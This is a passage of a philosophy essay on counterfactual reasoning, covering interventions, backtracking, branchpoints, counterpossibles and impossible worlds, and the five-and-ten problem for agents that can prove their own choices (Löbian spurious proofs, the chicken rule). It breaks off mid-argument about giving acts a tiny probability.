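No trial could tell these two models apart, because both predict the same recovery rates. As Beckers explains, the probability on Pearl's account could be anything from 0 to 1 if we don't know which model is true.

Beckers agrees with Dawid that some chances have no hidden cause, and argues that they can exist even in a deterministic world. To adapt his example, suppose X can be 1, 2 or 3, and these values describe the world in the finest detail possible. Y always equals X. Another variable, Z, records only whether X is 1. If it isn't, Y could be 2 or 3, so given Z alone, Y is partly a matter of chance.

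We can't remove the chance by adding a variable that settles whether Y is 2 or 3. Beckers requires every combination of values to describe a real possibility, so the new variable would have to divide the state X = 1 into at least two states, and we assumed that state couldn't be divided.

But he agrees with Pearl that such counterfactuals have answers. He proposes treating the outcomes under different settings as independent of each other. The patient's recovery with the pill is then no evidence of how she would have done without it, so the probability that she would have recovered without it stays at 1/2. Beckers proves that this is equivalent to Galhotra and Halpern's 2024 method.

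The proposal requires a model that includes every cause of every variable. If the patient's general health affects her recovery, the model has to include it. Beckers accepts that this requirement limits the proposal's practical use, but thinks people can meet it for systems they have built, including computer programs. The machine might have a complete model of its own software, but it is unlikely to have a complete model of its designer.

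### Antecedents that name no single change

An intervention needs a variable and a value. "If A had not fired" supplies both, but "if A and B had not both fired" doesn't, because it covers the cases where only A fired, only B fired or neither did.

Lassiter's *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* discusses an experiment by Ivano Ciardelli, Linmin Zhang and Lucas Champollion. A light is on whenever two switches are in the same position, and both are currently up. Most participants agreed that the light would be off "if switch A or switch B were not up". When asked to suppose instead that the switches were "not both up", most judged the same conclusion false or indeterminate. The two antecedents are logically equivalent, but "not both up" seems to make people consider the case with both switches down, in which the light stays on.

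Ciardelli and his colleagues therefore require the consequent to hold in every case that makes such an antecedent true. Lassiter thinks this is too strict. At a concert with 90,000 fans, it seems right to say that if not all of them had come, there would still have been a lot of people there. This claim fails under the strict rule because one of the possible cases is that nobody came.

Lassiter instead gives each possible intervention a weight proportional to its probability. In his firing squad, a colonel withholds the order with probability 0.01, and each of the two riflemen, A and B, fails to fire with probability 0.1. The weights are about 0.45 for only A firing, 0.45 for only B firing and 0.1 for neither firing. So the probability that the prisoner would still have died if they hadn't both fired is about 0.9. If the colonel is as likely to withhold the order as to give it, the same arithmetic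 gives about 0.15, though Lassiter's figure is 0.28. For the switches, the three cases are equally likely, so the probability that the light would be off is 2/3, which may explain why people were unsure.

But the weights are ratios of probabilities, so the problem of zeros returns. In Pearl's original squad, neither rifleman ever fires alone. If there was some chance the court would not give the order, all the weight goes to the case where neither fires, and the prisoner lives. If the order was certain, every weight is 0/0.

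Pearl warns against filling such gaps automatically. Suppose taxi drivers take 80 per cent of customers to restaurant 1 and 10 per cent each to restaurants 2 and 3. We had a bad meal at restaurant 1 and wish we had asked for either of the others. Conditioning on not going to restaurant 1 gives restaurants 2 and 3 a probability of 1/2 each. But the overall figures could be the same if one driver in ten always went to restaurant 3 and the rest chose only between restaurants 1 and 2. In that case, nine drivers in ten would have responded to our request by taking us to restaurant 2. Pearl concludes that when the structural theory gives no answer, that is a useful sign that the question is ambiguous.

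### Reasoning back to the causes

"If the lawn were wet, the sprinkler would be on" reasons from an effect to its cause. Philosophers call this backtracking, and interventions don't allow it. Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann point out in *Causal Explanation and Fact Mutability in Counterfactual Reasoning* that setting the lawn to "wet" cuts its link with the sprinkler. The sprinkler stays as it was, so the counterfactual is true only if the sprinkler is already on.

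Their experiments suggest that people do backtrack. In one, 58 students read about three balls. Ball C moves 90 per cent of the time that ball A moves and 10 per cent of the time that ball B moves, and on this occasion all three moved. Some students then rated whether A would have moved if C had not, from 0 for "definitely no" to 10 for "definitely yes". Others rated whether B would have moved. The averages were 3.36 for A and 6.13 for B. If the students had imagined an intervention on C, which would leave both A and B moving, both ratings should have been 10.

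Dehghani and colleagues think that people look for an explanation of the antecedent and change whichever cause explains it best. If C had stayed still, the most likely reason is that A stayed still too. People seem less inclined to change causes further up the chain. In another experiment, a captain decides to look for a missing child, the crew find her, and her weight sinks their overloaded lifeboat. When asked to suppose that the boat had not sunk, students gave an average rating of 4.5 to the crew having found the child and 6.2 to the captain having decided to search.

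This is good evidence about how people interpret counterfactuals when nobody tells them how the antecedent came about, but it doesn't show that interventions are wrong for someone who wants to know what A's own choice could have changed. In the firing squad example, the two questions have opposite answers. Eric Hiddleston's 2005 theory, which Dehghani and colleagues describe, lets a supposition change an event's causes if those causes made any other outcome impossible. In the original squad, A can't hold his fire after a signal, so we would have to suppose that the captain didn't signal, and then the prisoner lives.

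### Variables that can't vary separately

Interventions also require that we can set one variable without contradicting the rest of the model. Beckers notes that this rules out any logical relation between the variables. Suppose we add a variable N for the number of riflemen who fired, with the equation N = A + B. N is not an effect of the shots, although its equation looks like the others. If we set N to 0 and leave A and B at 1, we describe a situation in which both riflemen fired and the number who fired is zero.

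Mathematical facts are tied together in a similar way. We can't make 91 prime without changing the product of 7 and 13. An agent that tries to intervene on the output of its own program has a related problem, as the case of the five and ten dollars will show.

### When the past and the laws settle everything

Replacing A's equation seems harmless because real riflemen sometimes disobey, and the model leaves out whatever might make them do so. But if the laws of nature are deterministic and the model leaves nothing out, then the laws and the state of the world long ago together entail that A fires.

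If the rifleman had held his fire, would the past or the laws of nature have been different? Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, takes this question from Cian Dorr, who asks it about blinking. Either answer seems strange for such a small act. Lewis allowed the laws to be broken by a "small miracle", and Pearl compares his own mini-surgery to this.

Adam Elga (2022), following Arif Ahmed, turned the difficulty into an argument against causal decision theory. In Fusco's account of it, an agent chooses whether to raise her hand. She is highly confident in D, a deterministic theory of the laws. H is a statement about the distant past, which says that conditions then were such that, if D is true, she raises her hand now. She considers two bets:

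| | Bet on the laws | Bet on the past |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her hand | wins a prize if D is true | $1,000,000 if H is true |
| She keeps it down | wins the same prize if D is false | $1,000,000 if H is true, plus $1,000 either way |

In the bet on the laws, Elga thinks she should raise her hand, because she is confident in D. The bet on the past is a version of Newcomb's problem. She can't affect H, so causal decision theorists say she should keep her hand down and take the extra $1,000.

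Elga proves that no single way of supposing the acts can support both choices, as long as it respects two impossibilities. If D and H are both true, she can't keep her hand down. If D is true and H is false, she can't raise it. Write P-up for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P-down for those on the supposition that she doesn't. In outline:

1. Raising her hand is better in the bet on the laws only if P-up(D) is greater than P-down(not D).
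2. If her hand is up and D is true, H must be true. So P-up(H) is at least P-up(D).
3. If her hand is down and H is true, D must be false. So P-down(H) is at most P-down(not D).
4. Therefore P-up(H) is greater than P-down(H).

For example, if D has probability 0.9 on both suppositions, then H has probability at least 0.9 if she raises her hand and at most 0.1 if she doesn't. The difference is worth at least $800,000 in the bet on the past, far more than the extra $1,000. So she should raise her hand there too, contrary to causal decision theory.

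An intervention on her hand would support both choices that Elga wants, because it leaves the probabilities of D and H unchanged. But it does this by giving positive probability to contradictory cases, in which D and H are true and her hand stays down. D, H and her act are logically related, like the number of shots and the shots themselves.

Fusco accepts the proof but argues that it doesn't refute causal decision theory. The proof shows that the agent can't make both choices using the same probabilities. But she may start with the same probabilities in both bets and have different ones in each by the time she acts. As she becomes surer that she will raise her hand, she also becomes surer that H is true. The bet on the laws can make her surer of both, while the bet on the past makes her less sure.

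Fusco illustrates this with a man in Hoboken, New Jersey, who is 75 per cent confident that he will stay there today. A very reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted he would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted he would go there. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 to him, and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. On the standard theory of such deliberation, he becomes more confident he will stay, which makes staying look better still.

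Suppose instead that a predictor has put $20 in his bank account if she predicted that he would stay, and that $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever she predicted. He always gets $5 more by going, so he goes, and becomes confident that she predicted he would. He makes different choices in the two problems even though he began with the same opinions.

Fusco adds that if the agent faces Elga's two bets at the same time, they form a single new problem. Unless the extra $1,000 is worth more than the prize for the bet on the laws, keeping her hand down is no longer better in every case, so causal decision theory isn't committed to it.

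This is a reasonable defence of causal decision theory, but it leaves open what would have happened if the agent had done otherwise. Fusco takes no position on whether the past or the laws would have been different, and argues that the agent can choose without knowing. James Joyce's reply to Ahmed has a similar limitation. He says that if D is true, the agent cannot perform one of the acts, so she should consider only the cases where D is false. But someone who is certain of D and asks about a past event has no such cases to consider.

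### Going back to when it could have happened

Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, offers an answer that doesn't require a miracle. We rewind the world to a "branchpoint", a time when the antecedent and its negation were both reasonably probable. More exactly, we choose the time when their probabilities were closest to 1/2, or the latest such time if there are several. If A were so, the probability of C would then be:

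P(C given A and Prior).

"Prior" stands for the history of the world up to the branchpoint. If the laws are deterministic, it includes only the large-scale history and leaves out the exact positions and speeds of particles. Many arrangements of particles fit that history, and some lead to A. So A has a positive probability even though the laws and the exact past rule it out, and we can use the ratio formula again. The laws stay the same, and the past differs only in microscopic detail until the branchpoint.

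In Fernandes's example, your friend Clare meets you at a café. If she hadn't, you would probably have received a text explaining why. To assess this claim, we go back to a time when she might have had a mishap, such as slipping in the bath. If a mishap would very probably have caused her absence, a text is probable too. We don't imagine her inexplicably swerving past the café at the last moment.

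So the proposal allows backtracking, and its answer depends on whether the rifleman might have disobeyed the signal. If he always obeys, he has no chance of holding his fire once the captain has signalled, so the branchpoint must be earlier, when the court was still undecided. At that point, with p = 0.7 and q = 0.1, his chance of not firing was 0.27. In every case where he doesn't fire, there is no order and the prisoner lives. But if he hesitated after the signal and might well have refused, the branchpoint comes after the signal, so B still fires and the prisoner dies.

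The two methods also give different results when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose you decline to bet on a coin, and it lands heads. Pearl's procedure keeps the result of the toss, so it implies that you would have won if you had bet on heads. Fernandes prefers to go back to the time of your decision, when the chance of heads was 1/2. She thinks our intuition that you would have won comes from cases in which the outcome was already settled and we could in principle have known it.

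Fernandes limits the proposal to antecedents about particular times and places, so it isn't meant for suppositions such as 91 being prime. She also accepts that it doesn't reliably show what people control. Someone who swats whenever there is a fly, and only then, can truly say, "If I hadn't decided to swat, there wouldn't have been a fly there," even though the decision didn't put the fly there. Fernandes concludes that we need one method for working out what an event would be evidence of and another for working out what someone could have brought about.

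The machine may need both the intervention and the branchpoint. Suppose its designer switches on every machine that passes inspection, and the night shift starts any machine that has passed but is still off. If we intervene on the designer's act, the machine has still passed, so the night shift would have started it. If the inspection could have gone either way, the branchpoint comes before the inspection. In that case, if the designer had left the machine off, it would have failed inspection and stayed in its crate. The machine can use the intervention to work out how much depended on the designer's act, and the branchpoint to work out what to infer about a similar machine that a designer has left off.

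## If Hobbes had squared the circle: suppositions that are impossible

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed he had squared the circle, which means constructing a square with exactly the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved a result about π that implies this is impossible. So there was never a branchpoint at which Hobbes might have succeeded, and we can't intervene to make him succeed without contradicting geometry.

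People still have opinions about what would have followed. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, discusses a pair of conditionals based on an example from Daniel Nolan's work of 1997:

- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the Andes would have cared.
- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the Andes would not have cared.

Most people reject the first and accept the second, because the children couldn't have known about it and had more urgent worries. But both are counterpossibles, so the closest-world account makes both true. Philosophers who accept this result are called vacuists. Non-vacuists, including Nolan, hold that some counterpossibles are false.

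Williamson is a vacuist, but he opens with two conditionals that make his own view look odd. One is that if whales were fish, they would behave differently from how they do now. The other is that if whales were fish, they would behave exactly as they do now. Whales are mammals by nature, so presumably they could not have been fish. On his view, both conditionals are therefore true, even though they sound like rival answers to a sensible question.

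Vacuism applies only when the supposition is objectively impossible. We know that thinking has occurred, but it could have never occurred, so Williamson counts "if thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished" as plainly false. Likewise, the machine is certain that its designer switched it on, but the designer could have left it off, so vacuism doesn't affect the answer to the machine's question about its designer.

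### Why they all come out true

Lewis's clause about impossible antecedents can look like an arbitrary convention, but Williamson derives it from the way the account works:

1. Whether "if A were so, C would be so" is true depends only on which possible worlds have A in them, and which of those also have C.
2. If A is impossible, there are no worlds of either kind, whatever C is. So all counterpossibles must be true together or false together.
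3. "If A were so, A would be so" is always true. So they are all true.

A non-vacuist will usually reject the first step, and Williamson argues that this means giving up principles worth keeping. One is that if A could not be true without C, then C would be true if A were. Another is closure, the principle that whatever follows logically from what would be true if A were true would also be true if A were. A third lets us swap two names for the same thing. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, so a rocket that would have hit Hesperus would have hit Phosphorus. But a non-vacuist who supposes that Hesperus is not Phosphorus will want to treat the names differently.

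The non-vacuists Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno keep the usual rules for possible antecedents and drop them only for impossible ones. Williamson finds it hard to believe that "if" works so differently in these rare cases, since people seem to handle both kinds of conditional in the same way.

His best evidence comes from mathematics. If p were the largest prime, multiplying together all the whole numbers from 1 to p and adding 1 would give a prime, because dividing the result by any prime up to p leaves a remainder of 1. But the result would also be composite, because it is larger than p. Mathematicians accept both conditionals and conclude that there is no largest prime.

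This is a good argument against any theory that makes one of the two conditionals false, but it doesn't show that every counterpossible is true. A non-vacuist can say that we hold arithmetic and logic fixed when we do a proof, but not when we wonder about Hobbes. Williamson replies that nobody notices such a change of context. If there were one, we would expect it when we hear that a number would be both prime and composite, but we go on accepting the proof.

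### A rule of thumb that misfires

Williamson also has to explain why people reject the claim that the children would have cared. He thinks we usually judge a counterfactual by supposing the antecedent and then judging the consequent. As a by-product, once we accept "if A, C", we reject "if A, not C". This habit works well when A is possible, but leads us to reject truths when A is impossible.

"If 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too" sounds false, because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But we can also argue that it is true. Since 288 is divisible by 3, if 289 were too, their difference, 1, would be divisible by 3, and so would 290. On Williamson's view, we accept whichever conclusion we reach first and stop looking for others.

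He compares this with "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs". It sounds false, but logicians count it as true because there are no dolphins in Oxford.

Experts make the same distinctions in experiments. McLoone, Grützner and Stuart (2023), in *Counterpossibles in science*, gave 86 biologists two conditionals about a well-known biological model, with antecedents that many philosophers would call impossible. The biologists consistently judged one true and the other false. This counts against the view that the distinction is a beginner's mistake, but Williamson's rule of thumb also predicts it.

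Cases in which people accept both conditionals or neither are a better test. In experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* cites, volunteers tended to reject both "if houses were made of spaghetti, their engines would be noisy" and "if houses were made of spaghetti, their engines would not be noisy". They often said that if Plato had been identical to Timaeus, he "could" have had a small nose, and also that he "could" have had a large one. They were less willing to call both conditionals simply true, so they may only have meant that they didn't know what Timaeus's nose was like. The spaghetti answers are harder for Williamson to explain, because his rule can explain why we reject a conditional only in cases where we have accepted its opposite.

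Puczyłowski (2024), in *Why a Gricean-style defense of the vacuous truth of counterpossibles won’t work*, finds the same gap. Few people would accept "If 2 + 2 were 5, Plato would have been born in Paris", or the same sentence with "would not have been". Puczyłowski suggests that people look for a general rule they already believe, and accept the counterpossible if it is an instance of that rule. "If 2 + 3 were 6, 2 + 4 would be 7" seems right because adding 1 to one of the numbers adds 1 to the total. We can't find a rule connecting 2 + 2 with Plato's birthplace, so we reject both conditionals about him.

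Puczyłowski prefers this to another defence of vacuism, from Nina Emery and Christopher Hill. They hold that a counterpossible can be true but seem false because asserting it suggests something false, in the way Grice described. Puczyłowski replies that such suggestions disappear when someone insists on a yes or no. "Alfred finished his manuscript and went on holiday" suggests that he finished the manuscript first, but a "yes" to someone who only wants to know whether he did both does not. But Puczyłowski expects people to still say no when asked in the same way whether 2 + 3 would be 127 if 2 + 2 were 5.

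Puczyłowski admits having no data on whether people search for general rules. Even if they do, that doesn't settle whether vacuism is true, because a non-vacuist could say that people find the right answers through this search.

In *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, Torza (2026) points out a conflict between Williamson's rule of thumb and his view of necessity. Williamson holds that something is necessary if it would be true whatever else were true. To check that Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus, we would therefore have to accept that Hesperus would be Phosphorus even if it were not. The rule of thumb leads us to reject this, so we would wrongly conclude that Hesperus might not have been Phosphorus. The same reasoning would make every necessary truth seem contingent.

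Torza proposes that people refuse to accept contradictory conclusions only when the supposition is consistent. If we suppose that a figure is a round square, we accept both that it is round and that it is square. This removes the conflict, and the rule need no longer cause errors about counterpossibles. But it also weakens Williamson's explanation, which would then apply only to people who treat Hobbes's success as a consistent supposition.

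### Stopping a contradiction from implying everything

Non-vacuists also have theoretical reasons for their view. Sendłak (2021) argues in *Counterpossibles, story prefix and trivialism* that if every counterpossible is true, all necessarily false theories have the same consequences. It would then be hard to see the point of comparing rival theories in logic or metaphysics, where at most one could have been true.

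To avoid this, a non-vacuist has to block explosion. Suppose that Hobbes succeeded, but keep the geometry that rules it out:

1. Hobbes squared the circle. (We are supposing this.)
2. Hobbes did not square the circle. (This follows from the geometry.)
3. Either Hobbes squared the circle or fish can sing. (This follows from line 1.)
4. Fish can sing. (This follows from lines 2 and 3.)

In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction doesn't imply everything. In Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, for example, a statement can be both true and false. If "Hobbes squared the circle" is both, then lines 1, 2 and 3 are true, but line 4 can still be only false. The last step, called disjunctive syllogism, fails because it assumes that if "not A" is true, A isn't true.

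Relevant logics usually block the same step, but for a different reason. Their developers, including Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap, wanted an argument's premises to have some bearing on its conclusion. These logics also exclude "if the moon is made of cheese, then either it is raining or it isn't", whose second part is a logical truth unrelated to the moon.

Disjunctive syllogism is useful, though. If the keys are in the kitchen or the car, and they aren't in the kitchen, we want to conclude that they are in the car. Torza's proof of vacuism shows another way to avoid its conclusion. If A is impossible, not-A would be true whatever else were true, so if A were true, both A and not-A would be true. Together they imply any C, so by closure C would be true too. We can block this proof by denying that contradictions imply everything, or by giving up closure. Someone who gives up closure only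 for impossible suppositions can still use ordinary logic to reason about the keys.

Both approaches prevent us from concluding that fish can sing. But neither tells us whether the sick children would have cared.

### A model with one impossible world

Nolan and others add impossible worlds, which are ways that things could not have been. We can represent an impossible world as the set of sentences true there. The set can contain a contradiction, and it needn't contain everything that follows from its members. The rule for counterfactuals is otherwise unchanged. "If A were so, C would be so" is true if C is true in all the closest worlds, possible or impossible, where A is true.

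Here is a small model with one impossible world:

| World | Hobbes secretly squares the circle | Sick children in the Andes care |
|---|---|---|
| Actual world | no | no |
| Possible world, where Hobbes gives up geometry | no | no |
| Impossible world | yes | no |

Hobbes succeeds only in the impossible world, where the children don't care. So "if he had succeeded, they would not have cared" is true, and "if he had succeeded, they would have cared" is false. Without the impossible world, he would succeed in no world, and both would be vacuously true.

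We can add a second impossible world in which Hobbes succeeds and the children do care. If the second world is further away than the first, the answers stay the same. If it is nearer, they swap. If the two worlds are equally near, both conditionals are false. So the answers depend on an ordering that we haven't yet justified.

### What the model leaves out

An impossible-worlds account has to specify which impossible worlds there are. The most permissive answer is that there is one for every set of sentences. Williamson objects that this makes counterfactuals depend on the choice of words. "Furze" and "gorse" are two names for the same shrub. Such an account accepts that if this plant were furze but not gorse, it would be furze but not gorse. But it will usually deny that if this plant were furze but not gorse, it would be furze but not furze, although only a synonym has changed. Williamson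 says that the account treats the sentences as if they were in quotation marks.

An account that uses impossible worlds also has to specify which laws of logic hold in them. Because someone can suppose that any given law fails, some philosophers conclude, according to the encyclopedia, that almost no general principles about counterfactuals hold. Other non-vacuists avoid this conclusion by treating counterfactuals with logically impossible antecedents as vacuously true and making exceptions only for other kinds of impossibility. Kocurek and Jerzak, whose work the encyclopedia also describes, suggest that when we say "if the law of excluded middle had failed", we change the meanings of the logical words, so that the antecedent describes something possible.

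The hardest part is deciding which worlds are near. Brogaard and Salerno count how many sentences in each impossible world conflict with the background facts, and treat the world with fewer conflicts as nearer. If two worlds tie, the nearer one is the one that preserves more of the implications the speaker regards as relevant. Williamson doubts that counting will give a useful measure, especially when both worlds contain infinitely many sentences.

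Nolan was tempted by a more general principle, the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, which states that every possible world is nearer to ours than any impossible world. So if A is possible, the nearest worlds where A is true are all possible too. This protects everyday reasoning by ruling out counterfactuals such as "if I had struck the match, 91 would have been prime".

Whether to accept Nolan's principle is still an open question, because a world without matter is possible but almost nothing like ours, while a world where Hobbes secretly squares the circle and nothing else changes is impossible but seems very similar. Take the conditional "if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle or matter had never existed, there would have been no planets". On Nolan's principle, the nearest worlds that fit the antecedent have no matter, so the conditional is true. That seems wrong, since Hobbes's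 secret success would not have affected the planets.

A defender could reply that people tend to hear "if A or B, C" as two separate claims, "if A, C" and "if B, C", and that only the first is wrong here. The objection based on comparing worlds is harder to answer. We can say that "near" doesn't mean "similar" in the ordinary sense, but then we need another way to decide which worlds are near. Nolan's principle also doesn't rank one impossible world against another, so we can't use it to decide whether the children would have cared.

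Sendłak (2024) argues in *Wondering about the Impossible* that impossible worlds reveal this difficulty rather than create it, since closeness was already the main puzzle for possible worlds. This is fair, but for ordinary counterfactuals we at least have physical laws and a shared past to help order the worlds.

### An ordering that comes from mathematics

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, describes a case where we don't have to invent the ordering. A problem is decidable if some algorithm correctly answers every yes-or-no question of that kind in a finite number of steps. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide any of the following:

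- the validity problem: whether a given sentence of predicate logic (the logic of "all" and "some") is logically valid
- the halting problem: whether a computer program will ever stop
- arithmetical truth: whether a given sentence about whole numbers is true.

Relative computability theory studies which undecidable problems would be decidable if others were. If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be too, but arithmetical truth would not. Jenny argues that algorithms are abstract objects that exist necessarily or not at all, so it is impossible for the validity problem to be decidable. A vacuist, who holds that every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true, therefore has to say that arithmetical truth would be decidable as well.

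Mathematicians prove these results using oracle machines, which Alan Turing introduced. An oracle machine is an imaginary computer with a device that correctly answers every question about one chosen problem. A machine with an oracle for the validity problem can solve the halting problem, but it can't decide which statements of arithmetic are true.

A vacuist could therefore restate the theory as claims about what algorithms could do if somebody gave them the answers to a problem. Jenny accepts that this restatement gives the right results, but argues that mathematicians rely on the counterpossibles to explain what the formal definitions are supposed to capture. For example, Hartley Rogers's 1967 textbook introduces the subject with a counterfactual and then rejects one formal definition because it doesn't fit the intuitive idea.

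Other substitutes give wrong results. A "Zeus machine" would take half as long over each step as over the one before, so it would complete infinitely many steps in two minutes. For some pairs of undecidable problems, solving either one wouldn't help with the other, but a Zeus machine could solve both. If we asked what the laws of nature would have to allow for one problem to be solved, we would wrongly conclude that solving it would help with the other.

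*The counterpossibles of science* defends vacuism against Jenny's argument and similar ones. Since the restated theory has all the same theorems, vacuism doesn't seem to threaten the mathematics itself. Jenny's model is more useful for our purposes. It represents each world as a collection of problems that are decidable there. Each collection must also include everything that an algorithm could solve with the help of the problems already in it. Three of these worlds are:

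| World | Validity problem | Halting problem | Arithmetical truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Nearest world where validity is decidable | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| A more distant world | decidable | decidable | decidable |

The second world adds only what we could solve given a solution to the validity problem, so it is nearer than the third. This ordering follows from theorems about oracle machines, and mathematicians can check those theorems without first judging the counterfactuals. Jenny's account therefore passes all four tests of a usable answer for antecedents of this kind, though it still treats counterfactuals whose antecedents are outright contradictions as vacuous.

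Vacuism provides a definite answer about Hobbes but doesn't distinguish between impossible antecedents. An account that uses impossible worlds can pass both tests. To pass the third, that the answer follows from stated inputs, we would have to write down which impossible worlds are near. We could do that for our small model, but we put the worlds with indifferent children nearer only because we already thought the children wouldn't have cared. The model therefore fails the fourth test. Turing's theorems can't help us rank those worlds, or the worlds in which an agent does something it has proved it won't do.

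## Five dollars or ten: an agent that can prove what it will do

A computer program has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and its only aim is to get the most money. The program is deterministic, so its code settles which bill it will take. It has a copy of that code, so it may be able to work out which. To compare the bills, it has to suppose that it takes the bill it won't take, which, given its code, is as impossible as 91 being prime.

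In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use this five-and-ten problem to show how hard it is to say what comparing two acts involves, even for an agent that knows everything relevant about the world. They aren't predicting that real machines will have trouble with this choice, and people find it easy. Someone about to take the $10 may think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5." The thought is odd but harmless, since it still makes the $5 look worse. An agent about to take the $5 could have equally odd thoughts about the $10, and they would keep it from changing its mind.

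Conditional probability can't be used to evaluate an act that the agent is certain it won't perform, because the ratio formula gives 0/0. An ideal Bayesian reasoner that knows its own code always has this certainty about the acts it won't perform, because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including the truth about what its code outputs.

### How a valid proof leads to the wrong bill

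The agent could use proofs instead of probabilities. Let A be the bill it takes and U the amount it ends up with. The environment simply pays out the bill, so U = A. Demski and Garrabrant's agent works as follows:

1. Spend a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. On finding a proof in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
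3. If the search finds no such proof, take the $10.

We would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. In fact, if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. The culprit is this statement, which we can call S:

If A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0.

Suppose that S has a proof. Then:

1. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. So A = 5 and U = 5, which makes the first half of S true.
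3. "A = 10" is false, which makes the second half vacuously true.
4. So S is true.

So far we know only that S is true if it is provable. The agent can go through the same four steps, since it has the code for both itself and the environment, so it can prove "if S is provable, then S". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that a theory that proves this statement also proves S itself.

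The theorem applies to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Logicians can construct such self-referring sentences by coding sentences as numbers.

1. Suppose L is provable. Then the theory proves "if L is provable, then S". It can also check the proof of L, so it proves "L is provable". From these two it proves S.
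2. So if L is provable, S is provable. By assumption, the theory also proves that S holds if it is provable. So if L is provable, then S.
3. Step 2 ends with L itself, so the theory has now proved L. It can therefore prove that L is provable, and S follows.

So S does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it contains no mistake and S is true. The agent goes wrong by using a material conditional where it needs a counterfactual, and thinking for longer doesn't correct the error.

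They acknowledge that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 when it doesn't. Suppose the agent instead looks for any proof about what both bills lead to, tries short proofs first, and takes whichever bill the first proof favours. Then it takes the $10, because it can easily prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if we replace the environment with one that calculates the same payoffs in a much more complicated way, the straightforward proof gets longer while the spurious ones barely change in length, so the agent is likely to find a spurious one first.

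### Playing chicken

A spurious proof depends on the agent being able to prove that it won't take one of the bills. The "chicken rule" is meant to prevent the agent from proving this. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take a particular bill, and if it finds such a proof, it takes that bill. Vladimir Nesov calls this "playing chicken with the universe".

The agent can't defy a correct proof about itself. If it found a proof that it wouldn't take the $10, it would take the $10, and the theory would have proved something false. So if the theory proves only truths, no such proof exists and the rule never applies. The rule still blocks the argument for S. The agent can't prove that its theory is consistent, so it can't prove that the rule won't make it take the $10, and step 1 fails.

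Scott Garrabrant says in the discussion of *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018) that an agent with this rule will eventually prove that taking the $5 bill brings $5 and taking the $10 bill brings $10. He worries that an agent whose proof search has gaps might fail to prove "I take the $5" but still prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2", which would support a spurious proof equally well.

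One of the two formalizations in Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015) gets similar protection from the order in which the agent searches for proofs. It is a proof-based version of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The agent starts with the best outcome and checks, for each act in turn, whether Peano arithmetic proves that the act leads to that outcome. If it finds no such act, it moves on to the next best outcome.

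In our problem, the agent first looks for an act that it can prove leads to $10, and it might start with the $5 bill. If it could prove in arithmetic that it wouldn't take the $5, it would follow vacuously that taking the $5 leads to $10. But then it would take the $5, contrary to the proof. So there is no such proof, and the agent moves on to the $10 bill, which does lead to $10. The original agent avoided the $10 because a spurious proof made it look bad, and so the proof stayed true. In this version, a spurious proof would make an act look as good as possible, so the agent would take it and refute the proof. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the general result that such an agent gets the best outcome it can prove any act leads to.

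The method also lets an agent cooperate with a copy of itself. Suppose the two play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while one that defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The agent finds no proof that either act brings 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating brings 2, because its copy must do the same, and it cooperates. It does not need to be told which part of the environment is its copy.

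The protection disappears when the procedure analyses another program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", where High, Medium and Low would bring 3, 2 and 1. One can prove in arithmetic that this program never outputs "Medium", and therefore that if it did, the outcome would be 3. If the procedure considers Medium before High, it wrongly identifies Medium as the program's best option.

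Nobody could run the procedure as written, since it requires determining whether a proof of any length exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define a good decision rather than provide a practical algorithm. A more serious limit is that the procedure needs proofs of outcomes, which are often unavailable when chance is involved. An agent could use expected values instead, but then it would have to condition on acts it won't take, which again gives 0/0.

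Even when all the proofs exist, the agent can still get a poor result. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars from their own number; otherwise, neither gets anything. The person has heard that the agent is a very good predictor and writes 9. The agent can simulate the person, so it writes 1. Being the better predictor leaves it with $8 less than the person.

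### Why a tiny probability isn't enough

An agent may know its code perfectly and still be unsure of its hardware, so perhaps it should give every act at least a tiny probability. The ratio formula would then be defined for every act.

Demski and Garrabrant object that this makes the answers defined without making them reasonable. Suppose our agent gives one chance in a billion to taking the $10, and all of that billionth comes from cases in which a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. Suppose also that repairs cost $8. Then:

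P(damaged given that it takes the $10) = (1/1,000,000,000) / (1/1,000,000,000) = 1.

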